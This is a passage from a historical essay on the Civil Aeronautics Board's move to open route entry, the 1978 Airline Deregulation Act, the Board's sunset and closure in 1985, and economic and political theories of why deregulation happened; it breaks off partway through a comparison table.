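Open entry was legally risky. Before October 1978 the Board could grant a certificate only if the public convenience and necessity "required" the service. An opponent could reasonably ask how the public could require five airlines on a route when one or two had always been enough. The Act also provided for public hearings, but the Board was now deciding some cases without a full hearing. In December 1975 its members had thought that earlier court decisions prevented them from letting Federal Express use larger aircraft, which was a much smaller step than open entry.

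The Board could reasonably answer that the Act left its members to judge how much competition was necessary, and that experience in California and Texas gave them grounds to decide that the country needed more. In the Oakland case the Board also kept a hearing on whether each route needed new service, which preserved some of the traditional test.

No court is known to have ruled on the open-entry policy before Congress changed the law. Airlines did sue the Board over other matters. Braniff, Continental, TWA, Ozark and Allegheny were among the challengers in *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, which the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court decided on 10 July 1978. They had filed their cases in 1976, too early to concern the Oakland or Piedmont orders.

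That case lasted at least eighteen months, which suggests why litigation was a weak defence for the airlines. A challenge to the Oakland order at the same pace would have ended in late 1979. But both chambers of Congress had passed the deregulation bill by late September 1978 (Eno Center for Transportation, 2015), so the Board needed its policy to last only a few months.

Congress then changed the law for domestic routes with *Public Law 95-504* (1978), the Airline Deregulation Act, which called for an air transport system "relying on actual and potential competition". Applicants no longer had to show that the public convenience and necessity "require" a new service, and opponents now bore the burden of proof. The Act also directed the Board to set up simpler procedures that could omit a formal oral hearing.

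Congress kept the old test for foreign routes, and Owens thought the Board's multiple and permissive awards should still be valid there. He worked in the legal department of Eastern Air Lines, so at least one lawyer at a trunk carrier did not think the policy was obviously unlawful.

### Why American Airlines changed its position

Most trunk carriers had opposed reform because the bill looked worse to them than the protection they were used to. By the spring of 1978 Kahn's Board was already removing that protection under the old law, so airlines had to compare the bill with the old law as the Board was now applying it.

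| | Old law, protective Board | Old law, Kahn's Board | 1978 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rivals on an airline's routes | Rare | Any fit airline, in a growing number of cases | Any fit airline, unless an opponent proves the service inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity |
| Its own new routes | Long contest with other applicants | Easier, but case by case | Easier by law, with some routes granted automatically |
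| Leaving a route | Needs the Board's permission | Needs the Board's permission | Ninety days' notice, with safeguards for essential service |
| Raising fares | Needs the Board's acceptance | Needs the Board's acceptance | Up to 5 per cent above a standard fare without challenge |

An airline under Kahn's Board faced new competitors but still needed permission to drop a losing route or raise a fare. The new law would bring the same competitors but give the airline more freedom to respond, for example by claiming a route that another airline held a certificate for but had largely stopped flying. The bill that reached the Senate floor in April already offered a fare zone and automatic new routes, though the final terms were not settled until October. A law would also stay in force after Kahn left, which mattered to lenders who wanted to know what rules an airline would face over the life of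 a new aircraft.

Kahn cited Casey of American Airlines as an example of an opponent who gave way. He recalled thirty-two years later that in the spring of 1978 Casey "finally came out and said, in effect," that "If you're not going to protect us, get out of our way." The wording is Kahn's paraphrase.

Casey's earlier statements make the change look less sudden. In April 1977 he told the Senate that he was a firm believer in competition. When Robson reminded him of this later that year, Casey replied that he had gone on to explain what he meant. He still rejected the case for more competition then, but he already wanted Congress to pass some law and end the uncertainty. By January 1978 American was also among the airlines seeking the Nevada routes. This may have reflected interest in expansion, though airlines had long applied for routes partly to keep them from rivals.

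The dates fit the idea that the Board's actions influenced American. The Board announced its preference for low fares in December 1977, refused United's request for delay in January, and issued the Piedmont and Oakland orders in mid-April. But "spring" could mean before or after those two orders. The final awards to Piedmont and to Southwest's subsidiary came only in the summer, so Casey was reacting to a policy he expected rather than to passengers American had already lost.

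Congress gave him a similar reason to move at about the same time. The Senate committee had approved the bill in October 1977, and by January the Heritage Foundation was reporting that the full Senate was expected to vote early in the new session. According to Kahn, airlines came round to deregulation once they realised it was coming, and either the Board's actions or the Senate's could have convinced them of that.

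Levine did not describe a change of sides. In 1981 he wrote that the industry had "resisted deregulation strenuously" and that Congress had acted against "diehard opposition". He was disputing the theory that regulators serve the companies they regulate, and evidence of the industry's hostility supported his case. But he was also writing much closer to the events than Kahn was. Both accounts can be right if most airlines fought the bill for as long as they thought they could stop it. American changed sides too late to explain the committee's vote in October 1977, though the change may have helped the House pass its version the following September.

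## Who set the closing date, how was the Board closed, and why was it not revived?

The House of Representatives put the Board's closure into the 1978 bill. Its version, passed on 21 September, set the closure for 31 December 1982, according to the bill summary on Voteview. House and Senate negotiators postponed it to 1 January 1985, and both chambers approved the final text three weeks after the House vote.

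### Elliott Levitas and the sunset clause

Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, added the clause in the House. The bill summary does not name its author, so the attribution depends on other accounts. He had at first been cautious about reform. In October 1977 he introduced his own airline bill, H.R. 9297, which the Heritage Foundation called a "weaker reform bill".

His views on federal agencies may explain why he wanted to limit the Board's life. A profile, *Elliott Levitas Moderate Southern Democrat Leaves a Legacy Against Injustice*, describes him as a leading advocate of the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law. A sunset clause also gives Congress more power over an agency, so Levitas could have wanted tighter control of the Board without wanting fully open competition.

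He may also have had a tactical motive. According to Samuel's history, Kahn feared the clause would keep the bill from passing, and someone who preferred weaker reform might have welcomed that risk. Neither explanation is certain.

The White House does not seem to have pressed for the date. On 27 September, Moore and Eizenstat advised Carter to ask for the most competitive provisions possible when the negotiators met, and for the Senate's version of worker protection, which paid benefits only if deregulation directly caused serious dislocation in the industry. They did not mention the Board's closure.

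### What Kahn and Cohen said about closing the Board

The day before that memorandum, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation questioned Marvin Cohen, Carter's latest nominee to the Board, at a cheerful hearing. Senator Cannon, the chair, joked that critics of reform had been right to predict that low fares would not last, because Texas International had just offered seats from Dallas to Las Vegas for 39 cents and Braniff now wanted a dollar to fly from Reno to Las Vegas.

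Cannon then told Cohen that Kahn had stated to the committee "that it was his goal to work himself out of a job". This gives some support to Levine's later claim that the Board promoted its own closure. But the words are Cannon's paraphrase, and Kahn may have meant only that he wanted to end the chairman's control over routes and fares. Samuel's account could also be true, since Kahn could have wanted the Board to close eventually but thought that putting a date in the bill would lose votes.

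Cohen said he was "rather intrigued" by Kahn's goal. He thought it would be "a great distinction" to help a regulatory body "self-destruct", if that was in the public interest. Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky asked Cohen whether he would vote himself out of a job, or recommend that Congress abolish the Board, if deregulation worked. Cohen replied that he certainly would, and that he was "not looking for job security".

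Cohen's answer was clear, but he had good reason to give it. He needed the senators' votes, and the Library of Congress (2022) lists Ford among the deregulation bill's co-sponsors. The House had also approved a closing date five days earlier, so Cohen was agreeing to an idea that already had strong support in Congress.

### The dates in the law

Congress phased out the Board's powers over domestic passenger flights before closing the agency. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* set these dates:

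| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 December 1981 | The Board loses the power to refuse a domestic passenger route because the public convenience and necessity is against it |
| 1 January 1983 | The Board loses control of domestic passenger fares |
| 1 January 1984 | Deadline for the Board's report on whether it should continue |
| 1 January 1985 | The part of the law that established the Board expires |

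After 1981, a new airline still had to show that it was fit, willing and able to fly. The Board could still make an airline continue essential flights to a small town until a replacement arrived.

In the years before fare control ended, airlines could set fares within a zone around a "standard industry fare level", which was the fare in effect on a route on 1 July 1977, adjusted at least twice a year for changes in operating costs. An airline could immediately charge up to 50 per cent less than the standard fare, unless the Board found the cut predatory. From July 1979 it could also charge up to 5 per cent more, unless it carried at least 70 per cent of the passengers on the route.

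If the standard fare on a route was $100 in 1977 and costs then rose by 20 per cent, the new standard would be $120, and an airline could charge anything from $60 to $126. The Board had to measure costs per available seat-mile, which counts empty seats as well as full ones, so flying emptier planes did not raise the standard fare. This guarded against the ratchet effect that had helped to empty planes under the old fare rules.

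Some later accounts give a different date or law for the Board's closure. Voteview's summary of the final Act gives 31 December 1981, when the main control over domestic entry ended. The Library of Congress writes that Congress phased out the Board under a separate "Sunset Act". Congress passed a law with that name in 1984, but the Board's control of domestic passenger routes and fares had already ended under the 1978 schedule.

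The Board had one formal opportunity to argue for its survival, the report due in January 1984. The report had to compare competition, prices, small-town service and subsidy costs before and after deregulation, and give the Board's opinion on whether the public interest required the Board to continue. But the closure would take effect even if Congress ignored the report.

### Why it mattered which part of the system had an end date

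The Senate overwhelmingly rejected McGovern's proposal that automatic route entry should end in June 1985. Automatic entry let an airline claim a limited number of new routes without the usual test of public need.

Under McGovern's amendment, the supporters of automatic entry would have needed a second vote to keep it, whereas under the sunset clause the Board's defenders needed one to keep the Board. The vote on automatic entry might have come during a recession or after an airline had gone bankrupt. An established airline could also have put off adapting to competition in the hope that Congress would let automatic entry lapse.

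The final Act limited automatic entry to 1979, 1980 and 1981. Airlines lost little when automatic entry ended, because the general test of public need for domestic passenger routes expired on the last day of 1981.

### Carter's letter to the staff

Carter needed the Board's employees to carry out the new law five weeks after he had used them as a symbol of excessive government. On the day the House passed its bill, Carter (1978) said in *Airline Deregulation Legislation Statement on House of Representatives Action Approving the Legislation* that the bill would take decisions away from "five regulators and 800 Government bureaucrats".

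Carter wrote to the Board's members and staff on 25 October, the day after he signed the Act. He said Kahn was worried about how leaving would affect them. Carter told the staff he would understand if they felt "a particular concern" about losing their chairman just after Congress had planned the agency's eventual abolition.

Carter offered them two reassurances. He first described the closure as an achievement of "historic significance", in which an agency would deregulate its industry and then "terminate its existence when it has become unnecessary". He wrote that they could take great pride in the task. His description overstated the Board's responsibility for its own abolition, since the clause came from the House.

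He then told the staff that even without the agency, the government would still need people to handle international aviation, antitrust questions, consumer protection and subsidies for small communities. "I do not at all contemplate the disappearance of your jobs," he wrote. This addressed one of the main reasons an agency's staff might resist its closure. Carter could not guarantee every job, but the 1978 Act already named the departments that would take over much of the work he listed.

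He also immediately named Cohen chairman. A month earlier, Cohen had told senators that he knew "very little about the airlines" beyond what he had read in the previous six months. He had spent most of the 1970s representing mining companies and other large businesses in electricity cases, usually to oppose rate increases. Those cases had convinced him that the market was probably a better regulator than "any board of three or five or more members".

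### Running ahead of the schedule

Under Cohen, the Board gave up some powers before the law required it. On 20 May 1980, Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, said that a Board decision the week before had "virtually removed all regulatory restraints" from short-haul flights (Congressional Record, 1980). The statute would have let the Board keep some control over domestic entry for another nineteen months and over fares for even longer.

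On 7 May 1981 the Board sent Congress a legislative proposal to close it early, according to *The Changing Airline Industry* (Eschwege, 1981), testimony by a senior GAO official. GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) reports that the Board and the Department of Transportation both had bills introduced in 1981 to end the agency before 1985. Congress enacted neither, so the original date stood.

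The 1981 proposal is much better evidence of the Board's wishes than Cohen's answers at his hearing, because in it the Board formally asked to close earlier than scheduled. The Board made this request after a bad year for the airlines, when it could easily have argued that the industry still needed a regulator. But Congress had decided to close the Board more than two years before, so the proposal cannot explain that decision.

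President Ronald Reagan appointed Dan McKinnon, a former navy pilot and radio-station owner, who became the Board's last chairman later in 1981. The Board's report on deregulation, which the 1978 Act required, is dated 31 January 1984, a month after the deadline. In testimony that GAO summarised, the Board favoured giving the Department of Transportation authority over all remaining air transport regulation, so it was planning for a successor rather than asking for more time.

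The Board was still making rules, however. It proposed to stop airlines from biasing the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. It also barred new airlines from selling tickets until the Board had approved them to fly. Starting an airline had become easier, and the Board wanted to protect passengers from companies that might take their money and never operate.

### The duties Congress forgot to assign

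Congress had carefully planned the end of route and fare control but overlooked many of the Board's smaller duties. The Board set the rules on non-smoking sections, discrimination against disabled passengers, airlines' liability for lost baggage, and compensation for passengers turned away from overbooked flights. It received more than 8,000 complaints in 1983. The 1978 Act named no successor for most of this work on domestic flights.

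GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980), a report to the Board's chairman, first raised the problem. It recommended that the Board list the duties the Act had missed and ask Congress to reassign them. The 1981 bills would have settled many of these questions, but they failed along with the earlier closing date.

On 15 December 1983, Levitas, who now chaired a House oversight subcommittee, asked GAO to look again. He worried that air travellers might suffer "considerable and unnecessary disruption" in their basic protections, but he did not ask to postpone the closure.

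GAO's June 1984 report identified several legal problems. One section of the law let the Board prohibit deceptive practices and unfair competition, a power GAO thought would disappear with the Board. Another section required airlines to provide safe and adequate service. That duty would survive, but no federal agency could enforce it on most domestic flights, so passengers might have to go to court themselves.

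The possible successors disagreed about who would take over the policing of deceptive practices. The Department of Transportation expected the Federal Trade Commission to do it, because the department thought the law keeping the commission out of aviation would lapse when the Board closed. Officials at the commission thought the prohibition would remain. The Board wanted Congress to clarify the law.

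A larger problem was that states might be free to regulate airlines once the Board closed. The 1978 Act barred them from regulating the fares, routes or services of airlines that held authority under the Board's part of the aviation law. Most of that part would expire with the Board, so the bar might expire too. Closing the Board could then have led to more regulation, with airlines facing different rules in every state.

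Courts already disagreed about the scope of the bar. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in 1982 that the state's consumer protection law could still apply to airlines, while a California court ruled the other way on a similar law in 1983. GAO expected many expensive cases to follow if Congress did nothing.

GAO thought one agency should take over all the consumer rules and then decide which to keep. The Board had already run a small test of whether passengers needed such rules. Between 1981 and 1983, it exempted one new airline from the rules on overbooking and baggage. The airline still offered its passengers some protection, and its complaints per 100,000 passengers fell to about the industry average. But during the same period the Board was closing its field offices and sending complaints directly to airlines, so the fall may have had little to do with how the airline treated passengers.

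### What ended and what moved

Congress filled most of the gaps with the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, which became law on 4 October, less than three months before the Board closed. The Act gave the Department of Transportation any power that Congress had neither ended nor assigned elsewhere. It also kept the bar on state regulation.

| Function | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a domestic passenger route was needed | Ended on 31 December 1981 |
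| Control of domestic passenger fares | Ended on 1 January 1983 |
| Checks on new airlines' finances and management | Moved to the Department of Transportation |
| Consumer protection | Moved to the Department of Transportation |
| Subsidies for small-town flights | Moved to the Department of Transportation |
| International aviation | Moved to the Department of Transportation, in consultation with the State Department |
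| Approval of mergers and shared directors | Moved to the Department of Transportation until 1 January 1989 |
| Approval of agreements between airlines | Moved to the Department of Transportation, for domestic flights only until 1 January 1989 |
| Mail rates on domestic flights | Moved to the Postal Service, which would negotiate or take bids; within Alaska, only from 1989 |
| Passenger traffic statistics | Moved to the Department of Transportation |

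The department also inherited some minor duties under other laws, including the Animal Welfare Act.

The most disputed question was who should take over authority over mergers and agreements between airlines. In 1978 Congress had intended to give it to the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law. Justice still wanted it in 1984, and the Department of Transportation's own plan also assigned it to Justice. Airlines and their trade associations objected, telling GAO that Justice would be less sensitive to the benefits of cooperation and would stop granting antitrust immunity. Congress gave the authority to Transportation but set an end date for most of it. The secretary had to report by July 1987 on whether to keep or repeal these powers.

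Congress largely kept Carter's promise to the staff. Employees, including senior executives, moved with their work if it went to another agency, and the new agency had to consider their appraisals from the Board when setting merit pay. The guarantee offered less to staff who had decided domestic routes and fares, because that work ended.

### What happened to fares, seats and small towns

The early results were mixed. In July 1981 Eschwege told Congress it was too early to judge deregulation, because the change was gradual and would not be complete until 1985. He blamed a recession and rapidly rising fuel costs for much of the airlines' poor performance in 1980.

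| | Before: 1970–77 | After: 1978–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in fares per passenger-mile | 42 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Rise in the prices airlines paid for fuel, labour and other inputs | 96 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Rise in consumer prices | 56 per cent | 36 per cent |

Fares rose more slowly than airlines' input prices, falling relative to them by about 4.4 per cent a year before deregulation and 5 per cent a year afterwards. Other economic changes could account for this small improvement. Compared with consumer prices, the trend in fares was more favourable before deregulation. These figures neither confirmed the reformers' hopes nor showed that prices had got out of control.

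Airlines filled more seats, as economists had predicted. The load factor averaged about 55 per cent in the four years before deregulation, then rose to 61 per cent in 1978 and 63 per cent in 1979. It fell to 58 per cent in the 1980 recession. Airlines' return on investment fell from 12.9 per cent in 1978 to 5.6 per cent in 1980, excluding Pan American's profit from selling its New York headquarters. The average for 1970–77 had been only 6.1 per cent, so the Board's protection had not made airlines reliably profitable either.

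Small towns mostly kept their flights but got smaller planes. In the communities with the least air traffic, weekly departures rose by 0.9 per cent between October 1977 and October 1980, while the number of seats fell by 11 per cent. The average flight went from about 37 seats to 32. Direct flights between small communities declined markedly.

In the ten years before the Act, 137 communities lost all service from certificated airlines. In the first two years after it, only two did, temporarily and with their own consent. This was largely due to the Act's guarantee of essential service, which let the Board make the last airline stay until there was a replacement. The comparison still weakens the argument that the old system protected small towns, because so many had lost their certificated airlines under it.

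Airlines eventually learned to fill more than 80 per cent of their seats. Competition also ruined several well-known companies. Braniff went bankrupt in 1982 and Continental in 1983, although both flew again, and Eastern and Pan American shut down in 1991. Mergers left four airlines controlling most of the domestic market. Many airlines built their networks around hubs, airports where passengers change planes. Economists have found that an airline that dominates a hub can often charge more for flights there.

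Cannon had not been worried about having fewer airlines. He told Cohen in 1978 that the country had about 35 certificated airlines but almost no routes on which any two competed. If there were only five and all could fly anywhere, he said, the system would be almost five times as competitive. Cohen started from the view that a merger might reduce competition. Hubs partly supported his caution, because an airline gains less from the legal right to enter a route if it cannot get gates or connecting passengers at the airport.

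Twenty years after the Act, Robson wrote in *Regulation* that the public had benefited "by every reliable measure". This was too strong, since a traveller from a small town or a hub dominated by one airline could reasonably disagree. He admitted that markets have imperfections but expected market forces to correct most of them.

### Why Congress did not bring the Board back

The best chance to save the Board was probably between 1980 and 1983, when airlines were struggling and the agency still existed. Opponents of deregulation could have asked Congress to postpone the next date in the schedule. But the Board and the Department of Transportation asked for the agency to be closed earlier, and two of the industry's most important protections expired on time.

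By 1984 there was little support for keeping the Board. A few state officials told GAO they would like it to remain as a single place to deal with airline matters other than safety. They did not want to restore control of routes and fares, and they recognised that keeping the Board might not be realistic. Their second choice was to move its consumer work to the Department of Transportation, which Congress did.

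The transfers also removed practical reasons to bring the Board back. Small towns could still get subsidies, passengers could complain to a federal office, and the government could negotiate over international flights. Supporters of a new Board would have had to argue for government control over where airlines flew and what they charged, which Congress had deliberately ended.

That control would have been hard to restore. In 1938 Congress could give each airline a certificate for the routes it already flew. By the mid-1980s airlines had moved into one another's markets and new companies had entered too. New certificates would have had to freeze this arrangement or take routes away from some airlines. Levine's 1976 list of those who gained from regulation included weaker airlines, lenders and unionised staff, and some of them might still have wanted protection. But airlines that had expanded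 and passengers who had got used to discounts would have had good reason to oppose regulation's return.

Supporters of regulation now had to get a new law through both chambers of Congress and persuade a president to sign it, so delay worked against them. A bankruptcy or a bad year for passengers might make people angry at the airlines without producing agreement on who should control fares.

Some critics still want much more regulation. Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor, argued in his 2023 book Why Flying Is Miserable that the government should treat airlines more like public utilities. Federal disputes have often been narrower. In 2025, for example, the Department of Transportation dropped a plan to make airlines pay passengers cash for long delays they caused. The plan concerned consumer protection, which the department had taken over from the Board, and would have left airlines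 free to choose their routes and fares.

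## Which explanation of the Board's end fits the evidence best?

In the mid-1970s most political scientists would have expected the Board to survive. Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) describes the standard view as an "iron triangle" in which agencies, the companies they regulated and members of Congress all had a stake in keeping competition out. Researchers have since offered several explanations of why this alliance failed to protect the Board.

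A good explanation has to account for four facts. Economists had made the case against the Board much earlier, but reform came between 1975 and 1978. Most airlines opposed it. The Board's leaders asked for less power before Congress passed a reform law. And Congress closed the agency, although the main reform bills would only have loosened its rules.

### Why organised interests usually win

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a theory of why regulation so often raised prices. He argued that companies have far more at stake in any one rule than consumers do, which is the imbalance behind regulatory capture. Companies therefore organise and give money and other support to politicians who regulate the way they want.

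Stigler's theory fits the Board's first 35 years well and its last few badly. The airlines were organised and well financed, and most of them fought reform, so according to the theory they should have won. The theory also doesn't explain why an agency would ask for less power.

Other economists had already begun to revise it. Baily (1989) describes the main steps in *Summary of the Papers*. Richard Posner pointed out that regulators often made companies serve some customers at a loss, as when American railways had to keep running passenger trains they wanted to drop. Sam Peltzman answered in 1976 that politicians share out the gains from regulation, holding back some profit from the companies and spending it on selected groups of consumers whose votes are worth having.

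Gary Becker added that political pressure limits how far regulation can raise prices to benefit producers. Each further price rise costs consumers more than producers gain, and nobody gets the difference, which economists call deadweight loss. As that loss grows, consumers put more pressure on politicians.

### Peltzman's mechanism

In Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman asked whether a theory built to explain regulation could also explain its end. He argued that it could, because regulation should end once it brings its supporters too little. As Baily reports it, his account of the airlines has the following steps:

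1. The Board kept fares above cost. Until the late 1960s this brought the airlines and their employees a gain of about 10 per cent of revenue.
2. Airlines competed for the gain by adding flights. Jets gave them more scope for non-stop service, and the Board responded by letting more airlines onto long routes.
3. The average load factor fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s, so the cost of carrying each passenger rose towards the fare.
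4. By 1978 passengers were still paying high fares, but the companies no longer profited from them. They had little left to defend.

To see why this matters to a politician, suppose the fare is $100 and carrying a passenger on a fairly full plane costs $90. Cutting the fare to $90 would give the passenger $10 and take $10 from the airline and its staff, who are better organised than passengers and will probably stop the cut.

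Now suppose the airlines have added so many flights that each passenger costs $100 to carry, and that passengers value the extra choice of departures at $4. A $90 fare on fuller planes would leave each passenger $6 better off and cost the airline nothing. A politician who made that change could win votes and lose very few.

This helps to explain why reform failed in the 1960s, when regulation was still profitable, and why United could break with the other airlines. The timing fits less well. Planes were emptiest in the early 1970s, and the Board responded then with more protection. By the time Congress acted, load factors had recovered and profits were rising. When Peltzman presented his paper, Roger Noll and Michael Levine objected that the gains from airline regulation had been increasing. Their objection is weaker for 1978 itself, because the Board was already allowing discounts that filled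 seats, so some of that year's profit came from deregulation.

It is also odd that the airlines fought so hard for a system they no longer profited from. Henderson suggests in his Hoover Institution essay that they had learned to live with regulation and feared the unknown. Airline workers had a clearer reason, since many of them earned more than they could expect to under competition. Peltzman accepted that the unions may still have been gaining from regulation in 1978, but judged the companies' losses decisive.

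Peltzman could not make the same argument about trucking, and he conceded that the case did not fit. Unionised truck workers earned a premium of more than 30 per cent, which was still growing when Congress deregulated their industry. If workers' gains count against the theory in trucking, they should count to some extent in airlines too. His mechanism therefore better explains why the airlines' resistance could be overcome than why anyone attacked the Board.

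### Did the Board follow Congress?

In *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, Weingast modelled regulation as an equilibrium among Congress, interest groups and agencies. Members of Congress want to be re-elected and have little time to study agencies, so they judge an agency by whether their constituents complain. An agency can then serve its industry for years without interference and look captured. If public opinion or the balance of interests shifts, members start holding hearings.

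McDonnell applies this model to the Board in *What caused airline deregulation*. By the early 1970s, service competition, recession, fuel prices and inflation had pushed the airlines' returns below the Board's target, while intrastate airlines earned higher profits at lower fares. Weak profits on busy routes also made airlines less willing to support flights to small towns.

The Board responded by protecting airlines so blatantly that it embarrassed politicians. Besides freezing new routes, it regulated the size of coach seats and how much meat airlines could put in a sandwich. McDonnell concludes that interest-group politics and economists' ideas together produced deregulation, and he disputes accounts that give economists most of the credit.

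The order of events fits Weingast's model better than one would expect from the Board's reputation as a pioneer. Kennedy's hearings came before both the special staff's report and Robson's request for looser rules, and the Board proposed open entry at Oakland on the day the Senate passed its bill. The Board's leaders acted before the law changed, but by then senators had been attacking the old system for several years.

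Other facts fit this explanation less well. Kennedy's subcommittee had no authority over airlines. Senator Cannon's did, but Robson's 1976 testimony astonished Cannon, so Robson can hardly have been carrying out his wishes. Two months later the Board proposed a freer cargo market than either Kennedy or the Ford administration was proposing at the time.

A second paper, *The congressional-bureaucratic system* (Weingast 1984), leaves open whether Congress dominates agencies or merely shares influence over them. Weingast defends congressional control as a useful assumption, like economists' assumption that firms maximise profits. Shared influence describes the Board better, since presidents chose the chairmen who changed its direction.

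The model also relies on voters. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, argued that an agency will serve unorganised people only while its work affects how they vote. Few Americans seem to have voted on airline regulation, and in 1977 undecided senators got far more letters against reform than for it. Politicians probably bet that voters would thank them later for lower fares.

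If Weingast is right, a friendly Board might have gone back to favouring the airlines once the public lost interest. That risk would have been a good reason to take away its powers by law, though there is no sign that Levitas had it in mind when he proposed the closing date.

Mahoney, in *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, looks at changes inside Congress. Until 1970, committee chairs got their posts through seniority and kept them for many years, which let them protect an industry in return for its political support. Reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs and created more subcommittees and staff jobs. Kennedy's investigation, run by a visiting law professor in an area under Cannon's jurisdiction, looks like a product of these changes. But Cannon was still powerful. Kennedy needed his approval for the investigation's budget, and the bill moved only after Cannon joined it.

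### What ideas can explain

Derthick and Quirk give more credit to ideas. In a passage McDonnell quotes, they point out that "the most active and powerful organized interests" opposed deregulation and lost. They argue that when inflation or public anger forces politicians to respond, "events occur too fast and ideas mature too slowly" for anyone to invent a new policy, so politicians use the best thinking already available, even if it did not win on its merits when it first appeared.

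This explains the long delay. Lucile Keyes published an article against the Board's entry controls in 1949, and Caves followed with his book in 1962. According to an article on Econlib (2009), Sam Peltzman, then a graduate student at Chicago, made a short empirical case against fare and entry regulation in 1963. In his later theory, such articles have little effect on the outcome.

Economists' ideas were clearly not enough to bring about deregulation. President John F. Kennedy sent Congress a bill in 1962 to allow more competition in surface transport. According to Altshuler's *The politics of deregulation*, the bill never got out of committee in either house, and economists had no more success for the next fifteen years. Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, says that the reforms of the late 1970s rested largely on economic research, but that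 the pace of reform slowed sharply in the early 1980s. Good research was available before, during and after the burst of deregulation, so something else must explain the timing.

The strongest evidence that ideas mattered comes from inside the agency. J. Michael Roach, a Board lawyer, once had to write the justification for a route award knowing only which airline had won. He made up the reasons, and the Board did not change a word. Roach came to oppose regulation, left in 1974, and returned in 1977 to work for Kahn.

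Kahn's change of mind about gradual reform, like Roach's case, is hard to explain if officials simply protect their powers, although Roach did get a senior job out of the change. Kahn (1986), in *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, recalls that changing his mind took him some months at the Board, and Altshuler likewise says it happened within a year of Kahn's arrival.

Levine went further in his 1981 article and argued that Congress had made an honest mistake in 1938 and corrected it forty years later. He cited Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the original bill on the Senate floor and denied that it would freeze any airline's position. Levine thought it simpler to believe such statements than to imagine that a whole government had conspired to enrich the airlines.

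Speeches are weak evidence for this. Owen points out in *What Makes Reform Happen* that people with money at stake in regulation typically present their own interests as the public's. Levine's better evidence is that members of the Board accepted a loss of power.

Levine rejected one possible defence of the capture theory, that these regulators were unusual because they had university posts to go back to. He said that Robson and Cohen were practising lawyers with no such guarantee, and that their backgrounds were typical of regulators. He added that capture theories are supposed to hold whoever runs the agency. If an agency head's character can make the prediction wrong, the theory has left out something important.

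Levine attributed the delay to people's reluctance to disturb a system that seemed to work. This is reasonable, but it would have applied almost as well in 1985 as in 1975. His theory implies that Congress will tend to correct its mistakes, but it provides very little basis for predicting when.

### Politicians who take up a public cause

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whom they burden and whom they benefit. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he wrote that when a policy would burden a small group and spread its benefits thinly over the public, the small group organises against it but the public does not organise to support it. Such a policy needs an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the public's cause and often uses a scandal or crisis to get attention.

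Airline reform fits this description well. Kennedy spoke for passengers, who had not asked him to, and gained publicity by doing so. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* gives the same account, in which Kennedy and then Kahn turned academic work into law. It also credits Kahn with persuading Congress that the Board had to be abolished. The evidence for that is thin, since Kahn may have opposed the closing date.

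The idea of an entrepreneur also helps explain why an official would shrink his own agency. In an interview quoted in the Hoover Institution's essay, Robson said he had few views on airline policy when he was considering posts in the Ford administration. He expected the government to have no money for new programmes, and airline deregulation was already under discussion. Of the personal reward, he said, "you don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often". Robson led the Board for about two years and Kahn for sixteen months. An official who expects to leave soon may gain more from one memorable reform than from a bigger budget.

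Entrepreneurs are easy to identify after they have succeeded, but Wilson's theory does not by itself explain why Senator Kennedy's campaign worked in 1975 when President Kennedy's bill had failed in 1962.

### The consumer left and the economic crisis

Schiller finds part of the answer on the left. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that big business had sought federal regulation to limit competition. Ralph Nader's researchers updated similar arguments in *The Monopoly Makers* (1973), which had a chapter on the Board. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* shows that the reformers knew these writers' work. Kahn cited Kolko and Nader in his textbook, and Breyer cited both in his work on regulation.

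This background made it easier for a liberal senator to attack a federal agency without appearing to side with business. It also helps explain why the most prominent call to abolish the Board came from Nader. But the citations show only that Kahn and Breyer had read these authors. Keyes had also reached a similar conclusion in 1949, well before the New Left existed.

Altshuler gives a more practical reason for the consumer groups' interest. By the mid-1970s conservatives were gaining ground, and the groups had almost no hope of winning more health and safety rules. They could still win lower prices through competition, though this meant working against their old allies in the trade unions.

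Avent-Holt (2012), in *Organizing Markets*, puts the economic crisis of the 1970s first. He dates the mobilisation against airline regulation from 1973, the year of the oil shock. He thinks the crisis forced politicians to act but did not make deregulation inevitable, because the alliances they formed determined what they did. At a 1971 hearing on the airlines' decline, Senator Vance Hartke said members were considering "everything from total nationalization to total deregulation". In 1976 the federal government took over six failing railways in the north-east and merged them into Conrail, a company it owned until 1987.

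The railway bankruptcies may have made politicians keener to deregulate the airlines. Barnum wrote for FindLaw that key members of Congress "wanted to avoid a Penn Central with wings", referring to the best-known of the bankrupt railways. But the same fear could also have led them to support a rescue, or tighter controls to keep weak airlines alive.

Altshuler explains that deregulation had the advantage because other remedies for inflation, such as wage and price controls or tighter money, were painful. Economists agreed that regulatory reform would help only a little, but it seemed to have few side effects. Airlines also made an easy first target, because the industry was fairly small and its prices were visible to the public. The reformers were then lucky that the first stages of deregulation coincided with an economic upturn, so fares could fall while profits rose.

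### The predictions against the record

Most of these writers were explaining deregulation in general, so some of the predictions below, especially those about closing an agency, are inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | When should reform come? | What should the airlines do? | Should the Board act before Congress? | Abolition or looser rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture (Stigler) | Not while the industry is organised | Oppose it and win | No | Neither |
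| Falling profits (Peltzman) | Once regulation stops paying, by the early or mid-1970s | Resist weakly, or divide | Possibly | An end to powers that benefit no organised group |
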